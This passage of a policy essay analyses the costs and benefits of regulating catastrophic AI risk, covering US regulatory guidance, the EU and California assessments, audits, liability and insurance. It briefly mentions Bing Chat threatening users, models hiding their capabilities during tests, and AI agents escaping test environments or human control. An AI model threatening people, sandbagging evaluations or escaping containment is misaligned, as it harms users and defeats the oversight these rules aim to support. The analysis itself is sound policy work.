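The lower discount rate attracted much of the attention. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, published by the environmental advocacy group EDGI, argues that the lower rate makes analyses much more favourable to policies that protect future generations. At 2 per cent, a loss of $1 trillion fifty years from now has a present value of about $372 billion, roughly eleven times its value at 7 per cent.

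For many AI rules, though, the discount rate would hardly matter. If an audit rule costs the same amount and removes the same amount of risk every year for ten years, a higher rate shrinks the costs and the benefits in the same proportion, and the break-even point doesn't move. The rate matters when a government pays now to prevent a disaster much later.

Counting people abroad can make a much bigger difference. If a catastrophe killed everyone, the invented strict regime would break even at a probability of about one in 3,400 if only American lives count, and one in 80,000 if all eight billion do. An analyst who counts foreign lives lost in a catastrophe also has to count the costs of regulation to people abroad, such as patients who wait longer for a cure.

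In explaining the 2023 changes, OMB (2023) described several situations in which effects abroad could belong in the main analysis. One is a harm that crosses borders, where counting the worldwide damage might encourage other countries to regulate it too. Some commenters called such reactions too speculative to include, and others expected foreign governments to benefit without adopting rules of their own. OMB replied that agencies should look at the evidence in each case.

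For AI, the reaction of other countries matters a great deal. The strict regime breaks even at 2 per cent if the rival country adopts the same rule and at 3.3 per cent if it doesn't. If there is a one-in-four chance that the rival follows, the break-even point is about 2.9 per cent. An agency could probably make this calculation under the 2003 version as well, because a Chinese rule that makes Americans safer benefits Americans.

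The 2023 version's treatment of risk aversion is its change most directly relevant to catastrophes. Suppose people face a 1 per cent chance of losing half of their consumption. Their average loss is 0.5 per cent, but with η at 2 they would give up about 1 per cent to remove the risk. With the same chance of losing nine tenths, their average loss would be 0.9 per cent, but they would give up about 8 per cent. An analysis based only on averages therefore undervalues protection most when the possible loss is largest. Under the 2003 version, an agency can depart from averages if it explains why.

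Some researchers wanted OMB to go further. LawAI (2023), a group that studies law and AI, asked it to make clear that the "important" effects an agency must consider include catastrophic threats, even very unlikely ones. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) proposed an amendment to the circular and an executive order that would make agencies report publicly on catastrophic risks. An agency writes a cost-benefit analysis when it proposes a rule, so if it does nothing about a danger, it never has to estimate the harm that might result. No change to the circular can fix that problem, but the public reports would address it.

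### The order of January 2025

The 2023 version of Circular A-4 didn't last long enough to change much. It applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14192* (2025), signed on 31 January, had required OMB to bring back the 2003 text.

The same order requires an agency that proposes a new rule to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. Savings from the repeals must offset the new rule's cost as far as the law permits. For the 2025 fiscal year, the total cost of new rules, minus savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". From 2026, OMB sets a cost allowance for each agency.

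This test leaves out benefits. The invented strict regime costs $0.5 trillion whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent, so under the order an agency would need the same savings in both cases. But the regime's net benefit, including the $0.1 trillion of ordinary harm it avoids, is −$0.38 trillion at the lower probability and $1.6 trillion at the higher one. A cap on costs treats wasteful and valuable rules alike if they cost the same, though it can still be useful if agencies habitually exaggerate benefits.

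The order doesn't apply to rules related to national security, homeland security or foreign affairs, and OMB can exempt others. A rule against the theft of frontier models might therefore be exempt from the ten-for-one requirement, while a rule on hiring software probably wouldn't be. The order's definition of a regulation includes guidance documents and policy statements, so an agency that published non-binding advice on testing AI models could have to repeal ten existing regulations.

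Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) find in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the administration has directed agencies to repeal or cut back rules according to whether a statute requires them, "without regard to the benefit–cost effects". In a second order, from February 2025, it told agencies to repeal rules they consider unlawful. In October a senior OMB official dropped the requirement for regulatory analysis in such cases and set a normal review period of 14 days, compared with 28 days for other deregulatory rules. The 1993 order that requires benefits to justify costs is still formally in force.

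In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule on emissions from gas turbines. It gave the costs and savings for businesses in dollars but described the health effects only in words, because it considered the health benefits too uncertain to value in money. An agency that took the same approach to AI would count compliance costs in dollars but put no dollar value on avoiding a catastrophe, since every estimate of catastrophic risk is less well supported than the estimates for air pollution.

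Fraas and his co-authors published their criticism in a Cato Institute magazine. The institute usually favours deregulation, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility to the policy itself. They accept that earlier presidents sometimes pushed through favoured rules without adequate analysis. They worry that a future administration could follow the precedent in the other direction and adopt expensive rules without estimating the costs.

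Robinson (2025) points out in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that agencies often ignore the circular's requirements. Many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and some don't quantify any benefits. She considers training, data and research funding more important than the circular's wording. For AI, this would mean paying for research into what audits and safety tests prevent.

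### What an agency can do under the 2003 version

OMB doesn't seem to have revised Circular A-4 in 2026. In March it updated the discount rates in a separate circular on federal programmes, but these rates don't apply to regulatory analysis, according to OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026). Critics cited by EDGI have raised some legal doubt about the return to the 2003 text, arguing that the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act limits how OMB can change its guidance.

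Legal Planet calls the 2003 guidance on catastrophes with unknown probabilities vague, and recommends borrowing from the rules on uncertainty in environmental impact statements. The guidance is vague, but it doesn't prevent an agency from taking AI catastrophe seriously. An agency has several options:

- It can use break-even analysis for benefits it can't measure.
- When the science is too uncertain for probabilities, it can present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is.
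- It can use expert judgement to estimate a range of probabilities, including through Delphi studies like the one by Saeri and colleagues. A formal analysis of uncertainty is compulsory for rules with effects of $1 billion or more a year.
- It can postpone the rule to collect more evidence, as long as it weighs the value of that evidence against the harm from waiting.

Under the break-even option, for example, an audit rule that costs $20 million a year for ten years would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that destroys $50 trillion of output by one in 250,000 over the decade. If the starting risk is 0.4 per cent, the low end of the range implied by the forecasters' medians, the audits would need to remove a thousandth of it. If the catastrophe would kill 340 million Americans, a reduction of one in 17 million would be enough.

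An official could already use these figures in an analysis without choosing a single value for p. The official would still have to explain why audits reduce the risk, because a low break-even point is not evidence that a rule works. An opponent of the rule could fairly ask which dangerous model an audit would have caught.

### The EU's assessment of the AI Act

The European Commission's impact assessment for its 2021 AI Act proposal estimated the cost of the rules. The supplier of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have compliance checked, or about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value in total. Businesses using such systems would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

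The assessment mostly described the benefits in words: fewer injuries and violations of fundamental rights, clearer law and more trust in AI. A break-even calculation could have shown how large the benefits must be to justify the costs. If, say, 10,000 systems each cost €14,500 to bring into compliance, the total would be €145 million. At €10 million per life, preventing about 15 deaths would justify that cost. But many of the harms, such as unfair rejection for a job, aren't fatal, and there is no equally well-established value for those.

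The Commission didn't estimate catastrophic loss, which was understandable because its proposal covered uses such as hiring, credit and medical devices and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and national governments added those duties, which are the EU's main rules on catastrophic AI risk, during the negotiations, after the Commission had finished its assessment. Outside groups such as The Future Society therefore had to estimate the cost of these duties.

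In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a simplification package that would loosen some of the EU's digital rules, and claimed it would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The package also covers data protection and cybersecurity reporting, so only part of that sum comes from AI rules. Its main change to the AI rules is to postpone the duties for high-risk uses.

The €5 billion is a gross saving. The net benefit is this saving minus any harm that the postponed duties would have prevented. The figure is also a poor guide to the cost of guarding against catastrophe, because the postponement applies to high-risk uses and leaves in place the duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

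### California's assessment of its privacy rules

California's privacy agency had to assess its draft rules on automated decisions, which let people opt out when software makes important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The economists it commissioned estimated the cost of a wider package in the first year:

| Part of the package | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion |
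| Automated decisions | $835 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | $207 million |

The total cost is about $3.4 billion. Most of that comes from cybersecurity, and less than a third comes from the rules on automated decisions and risk assessments, so the full amount overstates the cost of AI regulation.

The individual figures are also uncertain. Nobody knew how many businesses would have to carry out risk assessments, so the economists calculated costs of $89 million, $177 million and $354 million for three scenarios and used the average. Industry experts helped them estimate the hours for risk assessments, but the economists extrapolated the hours for automated decisions themselves. The agency later narrowed the rules, which lowered the cost.

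The assessment estimated that the benefit from reduced cybercrime losses would reach billions of dollars a year. It described other benefits, such as greater control over personal data and less discrimination, without putting a money value on them. The benefits with a money value therefore come mainly from the cybersecurity rules, and the case for the rules on automated decisions rests largely on the other benefits. The assessment didn't include catastrophic losses, and didn't need to, because the rules aren't meant to stop a bioweapon or an AI system that escapes human control.

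The federal government came closer to assessing a frontier AI rule when the Commerce Department proposed reporting requirements. The department estimated the hours developers would spend on the reports but didn't convert those hours into dollars. The Government Accountability Office found the same omission in 76 of the 200 estimates in its 2018 review.

### Why the state frontier laws have no such analysis

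California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are among the few American laws aimed directly at catastrophic AI risk. None of them seems to have an official cost-benefit analysis comparable to California's privacy assessment, mainly because they are statutes. The president's orders on regulatory analysis bind federal agencies, not Congress or the states. California requires an economic assessment when a state agency writes a major regulation, but not when the legislature passes a law. Legislative staff usually estimate a bill's cost to the state budget, which can be close to zero even if companies pay millions.

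Bills also change until late in the process. An analysis of the RAISE Act as legislators first passed it would have been outdated once they changed which companies it covers. And legislators may not want an estimate of a compromise they have already struck.

These laws could still be good policy without an analysis. Their compliance costs appear to be low, and the break-even probability for a cheap rule is tiny. But without an official estimate of how much risk the laws remove, nobody can say whether the Illinois audit is worth more than the disclosure duties it adds to. New York's new oversight office can write detailed rules, which would give the state another chance to weigh costs and benefits.

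Fraas and colleagues suggest that Congress could have the Congressional Budget Office or the Government Accountability Office estimate the effects of major federal rules, including repeals. A state legislature could do the same for its AI laws. An office outside the agency that wrote a rule has less reason to make the rule look good, but it would have just as little evidence to work with.

### Assessing benefits that resist measurement

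Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, discuss how to assess AI rules when the costs and benefits are highly uncertain and the harm could be nearly existential. They consider break-even analysis and several other methods.

Environmental regulators use standard measures of risk to compare rules. The best-known American example is probably the social cost of carbon, which puts a money value on the damage from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. For AI, a government could set a standard value for lowering the probability of a defined catastrophe by one in a million. This would be $50 million if the catastrophe destroyed $50 trillion of output, or $3.4 billion if it killed 340 million people and each life was valued at $10 million. Agencies would then use the same value when they compared an audit rule with a licensing rule, but they would still have to estimate how much each rule lowered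 the probability.

Better qualitative reasoning could help. An agency could name a particular failure, explain how the rule would catch it and say what evidence would show that the rule wasn't working, instead of listing "improved safety" as a benefit. For a containment rule, the failure might be an AI agent breaking out of a test environment, and the evidence might be the number of escapes that developers report each year.

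Gibson and Tang also recommend treating regulation as an investment with real options, meaning the government can later delay, expand, revise or abandon it. An analysis that assumes a rule will stay the same for ten years leaves out the value of this flexibility. In the earlier example where the government learns the true risk after two years, starting with strict rules is worth $0.26 trillion if it can repeal them, but only $0.11 trillion if it can't. A review clause could therefore more than double the value of the rule, if someone collects the evidence and the government is willing to act on it.

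They think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the possible harm is so large. That advice is easier to accept for an audit rule costing $20 million a year than for a long pause costing trillions of dollars. Break-even analysis shows this difference. Their advice to keep rules flexible is useful in both cases, and a government can follow it even if it thinks the risk is low.

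## Do measures between the two regimes perform better?

Binding rules for frontier developers only would be a third option in the invented example, alongside light rules and the expensive alternative. Suppose that over ten years these rules cost $0.05 trillion, avoid $0.02 trillion of ordinary harm and remove a quarter of the risk of a $50 trillion catastrophe. They break even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.24 per cent. The table gives the net benefit of each regime compared with light rules.

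| Probability of catastrophe | Frontier-only rules ($ trillion) | Strict regime ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.018 | −0.380 |
| 1% | +0.095 | −0.200 |
| 2% | +0.220 | 0 |
| 5% | +0.595 | +0.600 |
| 10% | +1.220 | +1.600 |

Strict rules do better than light rules when the probability of catastrophe is above 2 per cent, but they do better than frontier-only rules only when it is above about 4.9 per cent. Strict rules have a further net cost of $0.37 trillion compared with frontier-only rules and remove another 15 per cent of the risk. Frontier-only rules are therefore the best of the three throughout the range of 0.4 to 2 per cent that the forecasters' medians imply. They also do best under minimax regret. For probabilities between 0.1 and 5 per cent, their largest shortfall from the best choice is about $0.02 trillion, compared with $0.38 trillion for strict rules and $0.6 trillion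 for light ones.

The third option does so well because it is assumed to remove more than half as much risk as the strict regime for a tenth of the cost. The next table shows how the results change if this assumption is too optimistic.

| Share of the risk that frontier-only rules remove | Break-even probability | Strict rules are better above | Largest regret ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.24% | 4.9% | 0.02 |
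| 10% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 0.38 |
| 5% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.51 |

At 10 per cent the option only ties with the strict regime under minimax regret, and at 5 per cent it does worse. The size of the catastrophe also matters. If it would kill 340 million people, strict rules are better than the original frontier-only rules at any probability above about 0.07 per cent, because the extra risk reduction is worth more than it costs.

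A budget of $50 billion over ten years would cover extensive disclosure and auditing but very little delay. If each of fifteen developers spent $1.1 million a year on disclosure and $5 million on an audit, the total would be less than $1 billion. Under the modest forecast of AI's benefits, delaying all AI by about eight days would use up the whole budget. Even if only a tenth of the benefits depended on new frontier models, a three-month review of those models would cost $55 billion.

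Five kinds of measure could go into such a package:

| Measure | Main cost | Evidence that it reduces risk | How easily a government can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Staff time | Indirect, from other industries | Easily |
| Independent audits | Fees, plus delay if release has to wait | Mostly theoretical | Easily at first, less so once an audit industry depends on them |
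| Duties above a computing or capability threshold | Depends on the duty | Depends on the duty | Easily, if a regulator can update the threshold |
| Liability | Legal fees, abandoned products | Some, for losses a company can pay | Usually only for future harm |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers' overheads, extra precautions | Mixed | Fairly easily, though insurers may lobby to keep it |

### Rules that produce information

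Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish substantive rules on what developers may do with AI, such as a ban on releasing some models, from process rules on how they do it, such as a duty to report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to require incident reporting, because the reports would supply the missing evidence.

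Developers have good reasons not to supply evidence of risks voluntarily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the causes. Lawyers often advise companies not to record dangers in writing, because a court may later read what they wrote. A legal duty to document risks takes away that choice. Casper and his co-authors list fifteen process rules, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States had adopted one, the creation of a government AI institute. US state laws have since added others.

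Such information can cost far less than it is worth. In the earlier example, knowing the true probability before choosing a regime was worth $0.19 trillion. Disclosure by fifteen developers costs about $0.17 billion over a decade, so it would pay for itself if it had a 1-in-1,100 chance of revealing that probability in time and the government acted on it.

The best evidence that reporting saves lives comes from medicine. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice data and turned them into best practices that helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths. Malpractice happens often enough to show patterns, but for AI catastrophes the data would have to come from near misses, which someone has to be willing to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on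 nine case studies from safety-critical industries to compare mandatory with voluntary reporting, and agencies that regulate with agencies that don't. A developer may tell more to an agency that can't punish it. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous database for the rest, like the one NASA runs for aviation.

Critics raise three objections to process rules. One is that the rules may change nothing, since a developer could file an accurate report about a dangerous model and release it anyway. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable practice, especially when a company has publicly committed to them. A developer that ignored its own published safeguards could therefore lose a lawsuit. This gives the documents some force, but only after harm has occurred, and it gives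 developers another reason to promise less.

Critics also worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. This is a good answer if the information is balanced, but incident reports record what AI systems did wrong and not the value of products that rules delayed. Casper and colleagues also warn that policymakers neglect whatever is hard to measure, and here that would be the cost of regulation. A government could reduce this bias by also estimating the delays.

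The third worry is regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves. Large developers know the most about frontier models, so officials will depend on them when writing standards. The developers could use that influence to burden rivals or keep the rules weak. A $500 million revenue threshold protects most newcomers from those burdens, but it doesn't prevent weak rules, and the American laws that have passed stay close to what the industry already did. A disclosure duty is less open to capture than a licence because no official decides who may enter the market.

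Capture can affect the debate over evidence too. Casper and colleagues note that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent appeal for "evidence-based" AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't list. One of the five was a vice president at Meta. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The case for AI insurance needs the same care, because much of it comes from people who sell that insurance.

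### Computing power or capability?

A regulator can measure the computing power behind a model before anyone has tested it, but computing power is a poor guide to danger. If a threshold wrongly covers ten developers of harmless models, the cost of the mistake depends on what the rule requires of them. If they only have to publish documents, at $1.1 million each, the mistake costs $11 million a year. If they face a three-month review and account for 1 per cent of AI's benefits, it costs $5.5 billion in the modest forecast.

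Casper and colleagues therefore defend computing thresholds for process rules, and want careful cost-benefit analysis before governments restrict particular models. A law could use computing power to decide who must test a model, and the test results to decide who must do more, including going through the two-stage approval described earlier. Neither trigger is reliable by itself, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, and an advanced model may hide its capabilities during a test.

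### Giving auditors a reason to look

An auditor may find no problems because the company is safe or because the auditor didn't look hard enough. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators to check AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good tests, and the companies observe this choice before deciding how careful to be.

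Suppose that good tests cost $4 million per company, poor tests cost nothing and find nothing, and companies take risks only when the tests are poor. The government can pay the regulator in several ways:

- A flat fee. The regulator earns the same for good and poor tests, so it saves the $4 million.
- A bounty for each unsafe company it catches. Good tests make the companies careful, which leaves nobody to catch, and the regulator loses $4 million.
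- A fee of $10 million, which the regulator forfeits if the government finds that it missed unsafe conduct. Good tests earn $6 million. Poor tests earn less than that if the government discovers more than 40 per cent of the failures.

Bova and colleagues recommend the last of these, which they call vigilant incentives. These incentives work only if the government has enough expertise to catch the regulators' mistakes, so private audits can't replace that expertise. Generous payments also make companies slow down even when the risk is low. Bova and colleagues would accept more of this over-regulation where the harm to outsiders could be large.

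The model isn't backed by data, but it points to a possible problem with the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. The auditor is paid whether or not it investigates thoroughly, and it could lose the contract if its report is harsh.

### Liability for losses that no company can pay

Liability doesn't require an official to predict which models will be dangerous. Under negligence law, a developer is liable if it failed to take reasonable care, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025). Sellers of defective products, and anyone who carries out an abnormally dangerous activity, can be liable even if they were careful. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) records that the EU never adopted its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

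Kolt (2024) argues that developers underinvest in safety partly because of competition and partly because others bear the harm. Liability addresses the second cause, but only up to the value of the developer's assets, a limit known as the judgment-proof problem. A developer with $1 trillion in assets would bear at most 2 per cent of a $50 trillion loss and 0.03 per cent of a $3,400 trillion loss.

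Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage. To see which AI developers it might apply to, he considers a $20 billion liability, about the most private insurers could cover for one company. He finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it but most start-ups could not, and he is unsure about OpenAI. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when he wrote, and in September 2026 Bloomberg reported that it was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. So for the biggest developers, limited assets are a problem mainly when losses go far beyond what private insurance would pay.

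Some proposals would trade liability for other safeguards. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary lawsuits, immunity for developers who accept audits and disclosure, and a no-fault fund that pays victims quickly. *Catastrophic Liability* suggests capping liability for developers who hold a safety certificate. With a $20 billion cap, a company with $1 trillion in assets would have 98 per cent less to lose in a catastrophe, so it would have little legal reason to do more than the certificate required. The trade would reduce harm only if the certificate prevented more harm than the lost liability would have. A no-fault fund helps victims, but it makes developers more careful only if riskier ones pay more into it.

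### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to reduce this by inspecting clients, charging careful ones less, leaving clients to pay part of each loss or refusing to cover them. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and that they are most likely to do so where companies would otherwise take too little care.

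He thinks frontier AI qualifies, at least for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers. Managers may leave before a rare accident happens, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. An insurance premium makes the developer pay for a distant risk this year. Suppose an accident that would use up a $20 billion policy has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The premium would be about $200 million before overheads, and a test that halved the risk would save the developer $100 million a year. But if the accident would cost $50 trillion, the same test would be worth $250 billion a year to society. Premiums can therefore motivate cheap precautions but not expensive ones.

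Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Trout also cites a 2019 study of drilling companies by the economist Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win market share, and have encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. They can do little about deliberate attacks, because people can't buy insurance for crimes they plan to commit.

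To get the benefits, Trout would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that its clients own. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it owns alone. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to monitor the other developers. But the developers would also own the body that sets their safety standards, which creates an obvious risk of capture. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund his study.

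### Why private cover runs out

Insurers rely on losses being independent, so a shared fault like the one in the earlier example of 1,000 banks would be a problem for them too. Suppose an insurer covers each of those banks for $10 million. If the failures are independent, about $190 million is enough to pay the claims in 99.5 per cent of years, the level EU rules require of insurers. If all the banks fail together, the insurer needs $10 billion. Shared faults are a realistic worry because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies provide the underlying models for more than 80 per cent of deployments.

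The 99.5 per cent standard also lets insurers hold too little in reserve for events that happen less than once in 200 years, or 0.5 per cent of the time in any given year. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the forecasters' medians imply a yearly chance of AI catastrophe between 0.04 and 0.2 per cent, which is below that threshold. No reserve could be large enough to cover a $50 trillion loss anyway. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, roughly 2 per cent of that amount.

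Insurers respond by limiting what they cover. Standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap each claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from November 2025 that insurers were retreating from AI because of possible multibillion-dollar claims. Even Trout and colleagues, who want a much larger market, advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now.

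Three older markets show how governments and insurers have dealt with similar problems.

**Nuclear power.** The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to compulsory insurance for American reactor operators. Operators and insurers had made clear that they would not go ahead without government backing. The arrangement made the industry possible but left the public to bear the largest losses. Reactors also need federal licences, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety record is due to insurers.

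**Cyberattacks.** In the 2010s, some insurers discovered that their ordinary policies covered cyber losses they hadn't priced in. The same may be happening with AI. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but only a fifth of businesses in another survey said they had mature controls for autonomous agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that AI insurers will reward good safety practices, as cyber insurers have tried to do. It also cites research showing that cyber insurers have struggled to find out which security controls work, even though their questionnaires keep getting longer. AI changes faster, so past claims will be an even poorer guide to future losses. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test AI systems directly, much as companies hire hackers to attack their own networks.

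After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover again. A promise of government support would help prevent this, but developers who expect a rescue have less reason to be careful.

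A government could charge developers for its support. Trout has proposed risk-based premiums even for catastrophes that no private insurer would cover, which would work like a tax on risk. But to set the premiums, the government would need the probability of catastrophe, which it can't settle. For a $50 trillion loss, the forecasters' median probabilities imply premiums anywhere from $20 billion to $100 billion a year for the whole industry.

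### What RAND's experts thought would work

In January and February 2025, Romanosky and colleagues used a three-round Delphi study to ask 24 American experts in AI technology and policy to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The researchers wanted to learn which measures could give developers an incentive to make a catastrophe less likely, and whether those measures were desirable and feasible.

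The experts rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising categories. They rated compulsory audits, compulsory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the worst. They were unsure about both the desirability and the feasibility of most categories. By the final round they had become more sceptical that most were feasible, and they saw little chance of comprehensive federal measures within five to ten years.

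These ratings are a reason not to assume that stricter measures must work better. But a measure can get a low feasibility rating because Congress is unlikely to pass it, even if it would be effective. The panel's growing scepticism may also reflect the discussion between rounds more than 24 independent judgements. Since the panel gave its ratings, Illinois has made audits compulsory, at least for procedures.

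By contrast, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises the larger Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, concludes that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement. Both groups could be right, because voluntary standards are the easiest to introduce, but competition gives developers a reason to abandon them when they become expensive.

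The measures that RAND's experts preferred would pass a cost-benefit test even if they left almost all of the risk in place. A package of disclosure and voluntary standards that cost $1 billion over the decade and removed 1 per cent of the risk would break even if the probability of catastrophe were 0.2 per cent, half the lowest figure that the forecasters' medians imply.
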